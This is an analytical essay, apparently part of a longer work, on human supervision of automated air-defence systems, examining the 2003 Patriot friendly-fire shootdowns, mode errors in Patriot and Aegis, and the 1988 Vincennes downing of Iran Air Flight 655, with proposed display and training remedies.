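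Hawley's explanation starts with Patriot's design. The developers automated many functions and left the operators to handle whatever the system couldn't. They paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. Hawley's team called this "undisciplined automation".

Operational tests revealed the misclassification problem, and developers looked for technical solutions but did not fully fix it. Everyone assumed that operators would catch the remaining errors, but nobody tested that assumption. The crews had to guard against a fault that neither their training nor their operating procedures covered.

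Training made this worse because the Army taught crews to fight air battles as a routine to master, much as it taught them to set up their equipment. An Army board of inquiry criticised the reliance on "rote drills" and considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Drills make crews faster in situations they have rehearsed, but may also make them overconfident, because crews that pass every drill naturally think they are ready for combat.

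The crews were also inexperienced. Hawley writes that after the Gulf War the Army reduced the crews' training and experience levels, and tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), he adds that operators need several years of full-time work to become competent, but the Army's personnel system usually moves them on too soon. Inexperienced operators have little knowledge of their own to check the computer's judgement against, and these crews worked in a culture of trusting the system without question. Hawley's team avoided putting too much blame on the crews, who had done what the Army had trained them to do.

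This account rests on a single case that insiders studied after the event. It can't show how much each factor mattered, and other crews from the same branch engaged real missiles successfully. Hawley also had a position to defend, because he had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 paper. But he wrote that paper 11 years before the shootdowns, so his warning was not hindsight. He says one of the Army's lead technical investigators told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about operator control and training.

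Hawley concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system", even if a person has to approve each shot. This makes sense because approval protects friendly aircraft only if the crew rejects wrong recommendations more often than right ones. A crew that approves 98% of both only slows the system down. The crew that shot down the Tornado did ask other units about the track, but they had neither the information nor the training to make good use of the delay.

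Better training might not solve the problem. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley says he no longer knows what adequate training for this job would be, and he doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated system at all. The West Point results are more encouraging, but the cadets had a much easier task. Each decision took seconds, and in the rounds Kahn and colleagues analysed, the picture contained the information they needed to check the advice.

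Hawley's team tried a different kind of training. With the Army's Air Defense School, they built a demonstration course in which experienced operators coached crews through deliberate practice. Hawley reported positive results, and units could later acquire extra training equipment. But the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

### Why more scepticism may not help

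Telling operators to be more sceptical carries a risk, because people can also distrust a machine that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes* misjudged an airliner even though the ship's Aegis system had correct data about it.

The West Point experiment doesn't show whether algorithm aversion or automation bias is more common. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures suggest that algorithm aversion is far more common, but they are probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues say that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. However, 702 people did five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them, or about 1,560 trials. The AI should have contradicted them in only about half of those, yet the published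 count is 1,592. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and the person rightly kept it.

Signal detection theory explains why operators who accept fewer wrong recommendations can end up rejecting more correct ones. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an operator scores each "missile" label by how suspicious it seems. The scores for correct labels follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while those for wrong labels have an average of 1 and the same standard deviation. A trusting operator who rejects only labels that score above 2 will reject 16% of the wrong labels and 2.3% of the correct ones. A more sceptical operator who rejects every label above 1 will reject 50% of the wrong labels, but also 16% of the correct ones.

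In the earlier example of 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, about 29% of "missile" labels were false. For every 1,000 such labels, the results would be:

| Operator | Friendly aircraft fired on | Real missiles let through |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 244 | 16 |
| More sceptical, same information | 145 | 113 |
| Trusting, with better information | 145 | 16 |

Sceptical supervisors shoot down 99 fewer friendly aircraft but let through 97 more missiles. Whether that is better overall depends on where the missiles would land and how many labels are false. If only 1% were false, the same change in attitude would spare about three aircraft and let through about 135 more missiles. An instruction that made sense over Iraq in 2003 could be disastrous in a war with heavy missile attacks.

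In the last row of the table, the operator is as trusting as before but can tell right labels from wrong ones more easily, because the average score of a wrong label has risen from 1 to 2. This improvement spares just as many aircraft and lets through no extra missiles. It could come from a working data link, a second sensor, or training on difficult cases.

Changing when people see the machine's answer might also help. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which prompting people to think more analytically reduced overtrust. They suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, or showing it only on request. This would be hard in Patriot, which classifies a track automatically and may leave the crew only seconds to respond.

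Teaching crews which labels to doubt is more practical. Hawley argues that crews have to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to look more closely. For example, a crew that knows the criteria for anti-radiation missiles are broad could be especially careful with that label when friendly aircraft are returning to base, without becoming slower to engage ballistic missiles.

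## How can a crew fire a weapon without intending to?

Knowing which labels to doubt helps a crew only if it can still decide whether to fire. On 2 April 2003, ten days after the loss of the Tornado, an officer at a Patriot battalion's headquarters ordered launchers to be ready for an apparent ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the officer had not yet decided to shoot. Two missiles launched almost immediately and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

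If Hawley is right, this was a mode error, an action that would be right in one system setting but has a different effect in the active one. Typing a password with caps lock on is a minor example.

### The same action in a different mode

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) quote the psychologist Donald Norman's point that changing the rules from one mode to the next causes more errors. A mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same action in different modes, so changing either the training or the machine can prevent it.

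One example is the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. While approaching the airport, the pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier, this also switched the autopilot to "open descent", which it would not usually have done by itself. In this mode the engines go to idle, the aircraft keeps its speed by descending, and the autopilot ignores any altitude limits the crew has programmed. The pilot had no reason to expect a new mode, so he probably did not check the display that showed it. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

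Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. During an aborted take-off, 65% did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, so they did not disconnect it. Only four pilots managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those said he was just following the procedure. Afterwards, some of the pilots who had made mistakes could describe exactly which modes had been active, so they knew how the system worked but had not used that knowledge during the take-off.

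### The night of 2 April

Patriot units had put launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado, and these could not fire until someone returned them to "ready" (called "operate" in some accounts). Hawley says that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any shot. *Army of None* explains that to fire at an anti-radiation missile, someone now had to ready the launchers and then approve the engagement. The batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so readying the launchers was the only human step.

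The Patriot units supporting the advance on Baghdad stood in a line along the main highway instead of spreading out over an area, and their radars may have interfered with one another. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that a radar can mistake a neighbouring radar's pulse for an echo of its own and calculate the position of an object that isn't there.

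Some crews already knew about false tracks, although *Army of None* calls this problem "novel and unexpected". Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion in Kuwait and Iraq, describes in *Blue On Blue* (2004) how false missiles appeared on its screens for weeks before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the operations centre door and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

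The track on 2 April was more convincing. Riggs's sources said it did not resemble any false track they had seen before. Several batteries appeared to be tracking it, the computer had calculated a launch point in Iraq, and the predicted point of impact was the position of Echo, one of the batteries. The battalion's command shelter showed the missile too.

Seconds before the predicted impact, an officer there, whom Hawley identifies as the battalion's tactical director, ordered Echo to bring its launchers to ready. Echo was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so two PAC-3 missiles launched. White, who was returning to his aircraft carrier from a bombing raid near Karbala, saw them coming, reported them over the radio and tried to evade them. The screen in the control station showed that the battery had destroyed a ballistic missile, and the crew celebrated.

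### Did the director mean to fire?

The official account differs from Hawley's. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. According to the summary, two batteries and the command centre mistook the F/A-18 itself for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre "ordered that two missiles be launched". If the director knowingly gave that order, he misidentified the target but did not make a mode error.

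Riggs supports Hawley's account of the order. Thirteen years before Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, Riggs reported that the order was to bring the launchers to "operate", and that this set off an automated launch. Central Command's wording is compatible with this, because someone summarising the events could easily describe an order that caused two missiles to launch as an order to launch them. But Riggs does not say what the director intended. Scharre agrees with Hawley about the director's intent, but he consulted Hawley for his own report.

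The evidence that the launch was unintended comes mainly from Hawley. He was well placed to know, since he studied the shootdowns for the Army and discussed them with the officer who led its inquiry. His account is probably right, but it may be impossible to confirm because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working.

It is also uncertain why missiles fired at a false track hit a real aircraft. Hawley infers that when the first missile's seeker switched on near the predicted meeting point, it found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army's investigators still did not know why, and he offered Hawley's explanation only as a possibility. Scharre's *Army of None*, published two years later, presents it as fact. Postol thought the missiles' homing might be faulty, because they should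 have searched only a limited area but changed course considerably to reach the aircraft.

If Central Command is right that the batteries were tracking the F/A-18 itself, there is less to explain, because the missiles went where the crew sent them. Postol's account of the interference could reconcile the two versions. He suggested that the computers might have matched false targets with real aircraft nearby, so a false missile track could have become attached to White's aircraft.

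### One order with different effects

The effect of the order "ready" depended on two settings. The table applies when the computer has already labelled a track as a ballistic missile and found it a valid target.

| Launchers before the order | Effect of "ready" in semi-automatic mode | Effect of "ready" in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | The launchers can now fire, but the system waits for a person to approve the shot | The first available launcher fires unless someone stops it |
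| Ready | Nothing changes, and the system still waits for approval | Nothing changes, because the system is already free to fire |

The order starts an engagement only when the launchers are on standby and the battery is in automatic mode. The new safeguard put batteries in that state, so an order that still sounded like preparation became an order to fire.

In one respect, the standby rule made the batteries less likely to shoot. If Echo's launchers had already been at ready, the battery could have fired at the false track without any order. Standby gave the director a chance to prevent this, provided that he checked the track before readying the launchers. In semi-automatic mode, he could have readied them first and checked the track in the time left. Readying them first makes sense to someone who thinks a missile is seconds away, and the new procedure for anti-radiation missiles also had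 the crew do this. Those missiles were the threat that had prompted the safeguard, and with them the director would have had another decision to make after readying the launchers, so he may have expected one here too.

According to Hawley, the director may have made the mistake because he didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode, or because he forgot under pressure what readying the launchers would do in that mode. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, lists both errors, misidentifying the current mode and failing to predict its behaviour, among the main sources of mode problems.

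The director also had less direct contact with the settings than a pilot does. He was in the battalion's command shelter, while the launchers belonged to separate batteries. Sarter and Woods point out that modes are harder to track when several people can operate the same system, because the effect of one person's command may depend on what someone else did earlier.

### Why automatic mode gave him so few chances

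Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built for nuclear war. Hawley says that once a Safeguard engagement was authorized, the computer controlled most of the battle. This suited the system's purpose because a pause for human approval could have let a nuclear warhead through.

The Army kept Patriot's automatic mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War situations. Operators could choose the mode and launcher state beforehand and abort a missile in flight, but the computer handled nearly everything in between. On 2 April the order "ready" served as Safeguard's green light, apparently without the director realising it.

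Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, is more optimistic about this design. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), he writes that both Patriot and Aegis can quickly revert to human control, which he considers especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. The controls allow this, but someone has to realise that they need to use them, and the director believed he was still in control until the missiles launched.

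### How Aegis crews set their own rules

Aegis offers more choice. *Army of None* describes four settings:

- In manual, the crew carries out each engagement.
- In Semi-Auto, the computer does part of the work of calculating the shot, but a person decides whether to fire.
- In Auto SM, the computer does more of the work, but a person still has to act before it fires.
- In Auto-Special, it fires at any track that meets its criteria unless someone stops it.

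A ship can use different settings for different threats. It might use Auto SM for aircraft but Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning. The ship's officers and senior enlisted specialists start writing these rules, called doctrine statements, months before they deploy, based on the missions they expect and the weapons they may face. The captain approves the rules. Once the ship arrives, the crew tests them with the weapons disabled, in case something in the area would trigger a shot. The captain can then activate individual rules or whole groups of them within seconds.

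In 2003, Patriot operators chose between a few modes whose rules engineers had written years earlier. An Aegis crew that has written and tested its own rules is more likely to know what those rules will do. Decision-makers on Aegis ships also tend to have more experience. Only the captain, or a tactical action officer with the captain's written authority, can activate the rules. Captain Galluch, who demonstrated Aegis for Scharre, had served for 18 years before he took command of a destroyer. By contrast, The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History* reports that when General Dan Caine described the Patriot defence of Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles in 2025, he asked his audience to imagine the tactical director as a first lieutenant aged 25 or 26.

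But this flexibility also makes new mode errors possible. The simplest is to confuse the names of Auto SM, which requires a person to fire, and Auto-Special, which does not.

More seriously, the active setting can depend on the computer's classification. Suppose a ship uses Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles. If the computer relabels a track from aircraft to cruise missile, the track moves from a setting that requires a person's action to one that does not, even though nobody has touched a switch. An officer who remembers choosing Auto SM for that track could wait for a decision that the computer no longer needs. This resembles the Bangalore crash, in which the pilot did not realise he had changed the mode.

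An Aegis crew also has many more combinations to remember than a Patriot crew. With two modes for each of two missile types and two launcher states, a Patriot battery has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible configurations. With four settings for each of five kinds of threat, an Aegis ship would have 4⁵ = 1,024. These numbers are illustrative, and a crew would use only a few of the combinations. But one button can activate a group of rules, so an officer has to remember which rules are in the group and how they overlap.

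Aegis has an equivalent of Patriot's "ready" order. None of the ship's missiles can fire until someone turns a key, called the Fire Inhibit Switch, from red to green. In the manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM modes, turning the key to green only makes the weapons available, but in Auto-Special it can start an engagement. During Galluch's demonstration, a simulated threat appeared while Auto-Special was active and the key was on red. He ordered the key turned to green, and the missiles launched within a few seconds.

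Galluch knew this would happen and intended it. His crew also turned the key back to red after each shot. He told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing in the Gulf for months with no rules active, as long as they were tested and ready. These habits make a mistake less likely, but the same turn of the key still has different effects in different modes.

### Should the director have stopped the missiles?

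After the shootdown, according to Hawley, an Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the director for not aborting the engagement. The board thought that, after the launch, he had enough evidence to abort. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome overestimate how easily others could have foreseen it.

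Hawley is the only source for the recommendation, and the Army does not seem to have followed it. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, and *Army of None* reports that nobody was found at fault.

The board had a point about the evidence, since a Patriot crew could recognise that something was wrong, even under pressure. Riggs explains that an operator could press a tab to see whether a target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. About 100 miles further south, the crew of Alpha Battery saw the symbol for the other F/A-18 in White's flight change from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. The officers had orders to launch, but they waited to examine its flight data and did not fire.

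But Alpha had more time because it was further from the front. It also made its decision before launch, whereas the board expected Echo's director to correct a mistake after the missiles were in the air. Riggs says the missiles launched before anyone could check the speed data, and the target disappeared a few seconds later. In those few seconds, the director would have had to notice the launch, check the track, conclude that it was false and get an abort order to the battery. He would also have had to say "hold fire", because "cease fire" would have let the missiles continue.

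Realising that he had launched the missiles by mistake would not have given the director enough reason to abort the shot, because he still believed that a ballistic missile was about to hit Echo. He would have thought that the battery had fired early but at the right target, and that aborting would leave the soldiers there undefended. To justify an abort, he had to discover that the ballistic missile was not real, and the unexpected launch gave him no evidence of that.

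Hawley does not say what evidence the board relied on, so its conclusion is hard to judge fully. If someone had told the director, while the missiles were in flight, that the track was false, the criticism would be fair. If the evidence was only the speed data, the board was asking him to do in seconds what Alpha's officers had done with more time and before launching anything. On the evidence available, Hawley has the better argument about blame.

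### What would a safer design cost?

The easiest improvement is to show what a command will do before anyone gives it. The director's screen could have displayed a warning that readying the launchers would fire at the track. A warning he could read at a glance would take a second or two at most, and it would help whether he had misidentified the mode or forgotten its effect. Displaying only the word "automatic" would help with the first mistake but not necessarily the second. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires "transparent feedback on system status", but an operator can know a system's status without thinking of its consequences.

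The main obstacles to adding a warning are expense and limited screen space. Bertuccelli found Patriot's display cluttered, with missile status shown in a single colour below the map, but noted that redesigning it would be expensive. A warning in the battalion's shelter would also need up-to-date settings from every battery, which an unreliable data link might not provide.

A second option is for the system to respond to "ready" by warning that it is about to fire and waiting for a person to confirm. Suppose that this takes three seconds. A crew has about a minute if its radar first detects a Scud 100 kilometres away, so confirmation would use roughly 5% of that time, which seems acceptable for one missile. If ten arrive together and each needs a separate confirmation, the crew loses 30 seconds, or half its time. A single confirmation for the whole group would avoid most of the delay, but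 the crew could then approve a false track along with the real ones.

If the director had been required to confirm the shot, he would have learned what he apparently did not realise, but White might still have been killed. Several units seemed to agree that a missile was approaching, and only seconds were left, so the director might have confirmed. But he would have made the decision himself, with a chance to check the target's speed first.

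Engineers can also make the dangerous combination impossible. For example, Patriot could switch to semi-automatic whenever its launchers go on standby and stay there until someone deliberately selects automatic again. Ordering the launchers to "ready" would then never fire a missile by itself. Sarter and Woods warn that designs which block or question commands work well only if the system can detect what the operator is trying to do. Otherwise they interrupt people at the wrong moment. A crew facing a real attack would need an extra action to restore automatic fire, which would take perhaps two or three seconds if they remembered it and much longer if they forgot. Forgetting would be a new mode error, because the crew would expect the system to fire automatically while it was still in semi-automatic.

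Removing automatic mode would also prevent this confusion. Every shot would then need approval, and the delay would depend on how much the crew already knew. Pressing a button takes about a second, but Bertuccelli roughly estimated that checking a target and its predicted impact point takes 10 to 60 seconds. He put the flight time of an Iraqi Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes, which leaves time for this check if the warning comes early. If the missile first appears a minute away, the crew has very little time to check it, and not enough to check ten missiles one after another.

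## How can a crew shoot wrongly when the machine's data are right?

The crew of USS *Vincennes* had accurate information, unlike the crews in both Patriot shootdowns, whose screens showed a missile that did not exist. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser's Aegis system tracked Iran Air Flight 655 correctly from take-off until two of the ship's missiles hit it, killing all 290 people on board. It recorded the airliner climbing steadily and answering IFF with a civilian code. The captain, Will Rogers, fired because his officers told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards his ship.

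The ship's data tapes survived, so investigators could compare what the operators remembered with what the system had recorded. Rear Admiral William Fogarty of US Central Command made this comparison minute by minute in the Navy's formal inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

### Seven minutes

The *Vincennes* was already in a gun battle when the airliner took off. Iranian gunboats had fired on the cruiser's helicopter that morning, and at 10.13 the *Vincennes* and a frigate, USS *Elmer Montgomery*, opened fire on the gunboats. Four minutes later, Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes behind schedule. Iran's air force used the same airport and had recently moved F-14s there.

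The table uses local time and nautical miles.

| Time | Airliner's distance and altitude | On the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|
| 10.17 | 47 miles, just after take-off | An operator labels the track "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 10.18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor looks for the flight in the airline timetable |
| 10.19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship begins sending radio warnings |
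| 10.20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14; a round jams in the forward gun |
| 10.21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10.22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| 10.23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, an operator reports that the aircraft is descending |
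| 10.24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Two missiles launch; they hit the airliner at 8 miles and 13,500 feet |

Rogers had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and he had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. The ship had turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear, and the turn threw books and loose equipment around the combat information centre. At 10.21 an officer jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this.

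The airliner never answered the warnings, but its silence was weak evidence of hostility, like the Tornado's missing IFF reply. Five warnings went out on a military frequency that airliners do not use. Four went out on the civilian distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to it because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two sets of controllers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*, a separate inquiry by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, found that only one challenge was specifically coded for this aircraft and that the *Vincennes* could not hear the pilot's conversations with air traffic control.

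### How a climbing airliner became a descending fighter

The mistaken identification began with a genuine IFF code that came from another aircraft. The airliner was sending code 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The supervisor also saw code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode that the airliner had no equipment to send, and the ship's intelligence linked that code with Iranian F-14s.

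The supervisor used a separate IFF display that showed replies from a chosen range, the "range gate". When he selected the airliner, the gate settled near Bandar Abbas, but it did not follow the aircraft as it flew away. He left it there for almost 90 seconds, while the airliner flew about six miles. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply he saw. Fogarty could not establish which aircraft it was. The main Aegis system, which matches IFF replies to tracks, showed only 6760.

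The airline timetable should have given the crew doubts, but they could not find the flight in it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this to the darkness of the room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure.

An officer then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens that Rogers and his senior officers were watching. These screens could show a track's label, position, course and speed, but not its current altitude. The altitude, which was the best evidence against the label, appeared as a number on the officers' individual consoles. One large screen also showed the airliner's 20-mile-wide route as a single line. The airliner was between three and four miles from the centre, well inside the route, but Rogers considered this suspicious because the airliners he had seen kept to the centreline.

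Even on a console, an operator had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Between 16 and 12 miles from the ship, Flight 655 climbed 1,140 feet in about 38 seconds, or roughly 30 feet a second. An officer who looked twice, ten seconds apart, might have seen 11,500 feet and then 11,800. To recognise the climb, he would have had to remember the first reading while following a gun battle.

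The most damaging reports came from the tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the senior officers over a crowded internal voice circuit. Fogarty suggests that he confused range with altitude, or called out only the range and others took it for altitude. The reported figures fit this explanation quite well. If someone hears "11, 10, 9" miles as thousands of feet, the aircraft seems to descend 1,000 feet per mile, the rate the coordinator reported. He remembered the aircraft at 11,000 feet until it was 11 miles away, and then at 10,000 feet at 10 miles. It was actually at 12,950 feet.

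Rogers's senior air-defence officer passed the reports on without checking the console directly in front of him. He said he had relied on people he knew to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them."

### Did someone look up the wrong track number?

The ship first reported the airliner under track number 4474. The coordinator recalled that the number changed to 4131 while the plane was still more than 30 miles away. By 10.22, 4474 belonged to another aircraft, 110 miles from the ship. Later analysts have inferred that someone who still thought of the airliner as 4474 called up that number and read the other aircraft's data.

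According to the later theory, a person used an old track number after the system had given it to a different aircraft. Fogarty did not find this. He concluded that no "crossover" of tracks had occurred, because the data link had never given two aircraft the same number at once. His conclusion doesn't rule out the theory, which doesn't require two aircraft to have had the same number at the same time.

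Some details in Fogarty's timeline support the theory. At 10.22 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds, and by then the number referred to an aircraft flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 and 450 knots, although the airliner's recorded speed never exceeded 385 knots before the missiles hit.

The timing weakens the theory that a wrong track number caused the error. Track 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, by about 10.23.45 at the latest. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and concluded that the coordinator first reported a descent after that. A wrong number might explain why some operators mistakenly remembered a descent at 20 to 25 miles, but it is a poor explanation for the coordinator's last reports. The timeline also does not show whether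 the other aircraft was descending, so the theory remains a plausible inference about part of the error.

### Scenario fulfilment

When the testimony and the tapes disagreed, Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. Based on their advice, he suggested that the coordinator had distorted the data in an "unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The investigation's term for this is "scenario fulfillment". A person who is certain that an attack has begun may overlook a number that contradicts this belief, or misread it as one that supports it.

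The crew had many reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of Iranian action over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iranian fighters had flown from Bandar Abbas during a battle with American ships in April. An Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS *Stark* the year before. On the morning of the shootdown, an Iranian patrol aircraft that could have guided an attacker was flying to the west.

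A rival explanation is that the equipment made these mistakes easy. This accounts well for the first error, since the range gate would have misled a calm operator too. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) also supports this explanation. It describes simulator tests in which experienced naval officers, outside combat, mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033 and remembered climbing aircraft as descending.

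Confusing displays should produce mistakes in both directions, but almost all the important mistakes on the *Vincennes* made the aircraft look more dangerous. Operators could also read the altitude. In the ship's own transmitted warnings, they read out altitudes that rose from 4,000 to 10,000 feet, in agreement with the system. The officers in the simulators showed a similar bias, sometimes keeping their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information.

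Most likely, the equipment caused the first error and the expectation of an attack kept the crew from correcting it. It is unclear how much each contributed to the false report of a descent, because a simple confusion of range and altitude would have looked the same from outside. "Scenario fulfilment" is also hard to disprove afterwards, since almost any mistake that fits the expected attack can count as an example of it. The medical advisers said only that the concept "could seem as applying".

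Some of the apparent misreadings may also be false memories. Several operators remembered an altitude of around 7,800 feet at or before launch, and one said he could not get the figure out of his mind. According to the tapes, the airliner was at 7,800 feet as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. The crew nevertheless reported this altitude to their superiors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe's first public account had the aircraft diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet.

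### What another ship saw

The frigate USS *Sides* was about 18 miles from the *Vincennes* and tracked the same aircraft. At 10.21 two of its crew concluded that it was a "Haj flight", the sailors' name for this regular service. They said they had told the ship's tactical action officer, but he did not remember hearing it.

The captain, David Carlson, judged the aircraft harmless without knowing it was an airliner. Its course would not bring it close to his ship, it was not emitting a fighter's radar signals, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and similar flights had caused no trouble before. He noted that it was at 11,000 feet and turned his attention to the patrol aircraft. The U.S. Naval Institute says he learned only after the shootdown that his specialists had correctly identified the commercial transponder.

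The *Sides* had received the same general warnings about Iran, and the *Vincennes* had told other ships that the aircraft was an F-14. The crew of the *Sides* still read the altitude correctly, so the warnings and the label alone were not enough to make a crew think the aircraft was descending.

However, the comparison can't show which other difference mattered. The *Sides* was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was flying past it rather than towards it. The operators on the *Sides* do not seem to have seen the misleading Mode II code. There were also no data tapes from the ship, so the evidence about its crew comes from testimony they gave after learning that the aircraft was an airliner.

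In an article the following year, Carlson wrote that the *Vincennes* had a reputation for aggression and the nickname "Robo Cruiser", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. Stars and Stripes' *Vincennes probably sought encounter officer contends* (1989) reports that he thought the cruiser had probably provoked the fight with the gunboats. If so, Rogers's decisions helped create the pressure under which his crew misjudged the airliner. But when his air-defence officer asked to engage at 20 miles, Rogers waited because the aircraft was not emitting a fighter's radar signals.

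On both the *Sides* and the *Vincennes*, someone correctly suspected that the aircraft was a commercial flight, but this did not change the captain's assessment. Fogarty's published timeline records no message from the *Sides* sharing its suspicion with the *Vincennes*.

### Would trusting the machine have saved the airliner?

Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the information in the Aegis system, he "might not have engaged". The case is a poor example of automation bias because the crew trusted one another's spoken reports over correct data. Advice to be more sceptical of the computer would have addressed the wrong problem. The Mode II code is a partial exception, because the supervisor trusted a machine's display without checking which part of the sky it referred to.

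Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of it "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it settled the question, because the aircraft was flying towards the ship from a military airfield without answering, whether or not it was descending. He also pointed out that Aegis could not identify aircraft types and a plane at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

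Crowe is right that the correct data would not have proved the aircraft was civilian. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly explain in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (1996) that officers generally consider aircraft above 20,000 feet harmless and those below 10,000 feet more threatening. Flight 655 spent its last two minutes between these altitudes, where officers need other clues. But its climb was one of those clues, and Rogers had already held his fire once when the evidence was incomplete. An accurate report would have given him a reason to wait again, though he might still have fired.

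The officers also disagreed about blame. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence officer for not checking the reports, but the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

### New displays and team training

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF range gate follow the selected track. Crowe wanted a display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Carlucci promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

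The Navy also started a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), partly because of the attack on the *Stark*, according to Hutchins and colleagues. The ship's captain had held his fire because he believed an approaching aircraft was harmless, and members of his crew died. The researchers therefore had to help officers judge aircraft more accurately, not just make them slower to shoot.

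A prototype display put an arrow beside each selected track to show whether it was climbing, level or descending. Another panel plotted the track's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed its history, so officers did not have to remember earlier numbers. A third listed the current assessment's assumptions and the evidence for and against it. On the *Vincennes*, such a list could have shown the aircraft's steady climb next to its F-14 label.

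Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the display with eight experienced teams, each built around a captain and a tactical action officer. Every team worked through two simulated missions with the display and two without it. With the display, the teams identified significantly more of the important tracks early and midway through a mission, but not towards the end. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They exchanged less basic sensor data by voice and had less need to clarify a track's speed or altitude. The officers rated the display's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

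These results suggest that the display helped officers follow what was happening, but they do not show that it would prevent a mistaken shootdown. The published measures do not include how often officers attacked harmless aircraft, and better defence against real threats does not show that such attacks would be rarer. The researchers expected the list of evidence to help officers avoid this mistake, and the officers rated it highly for that purpose, but the experiment could not separate the effects of individual panels. *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1998) adds that significant work remained on how best to design such systems and train their users.

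The training part of TADMUS dealt with problems that a display cannot solve, such as an officer passing on a shouted report without checking it. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, say that earlier experiments had shown that the training improved performance under stress. The full training would have taken a team about 12½ hours, so they designed a version that took about 5½. It began with computer lessons on decision-making and a short workshop on teamwork. The team then ran simulated missions and reviewed its mistakes, using a replay on the new display to compare what members had believed with what had happened.

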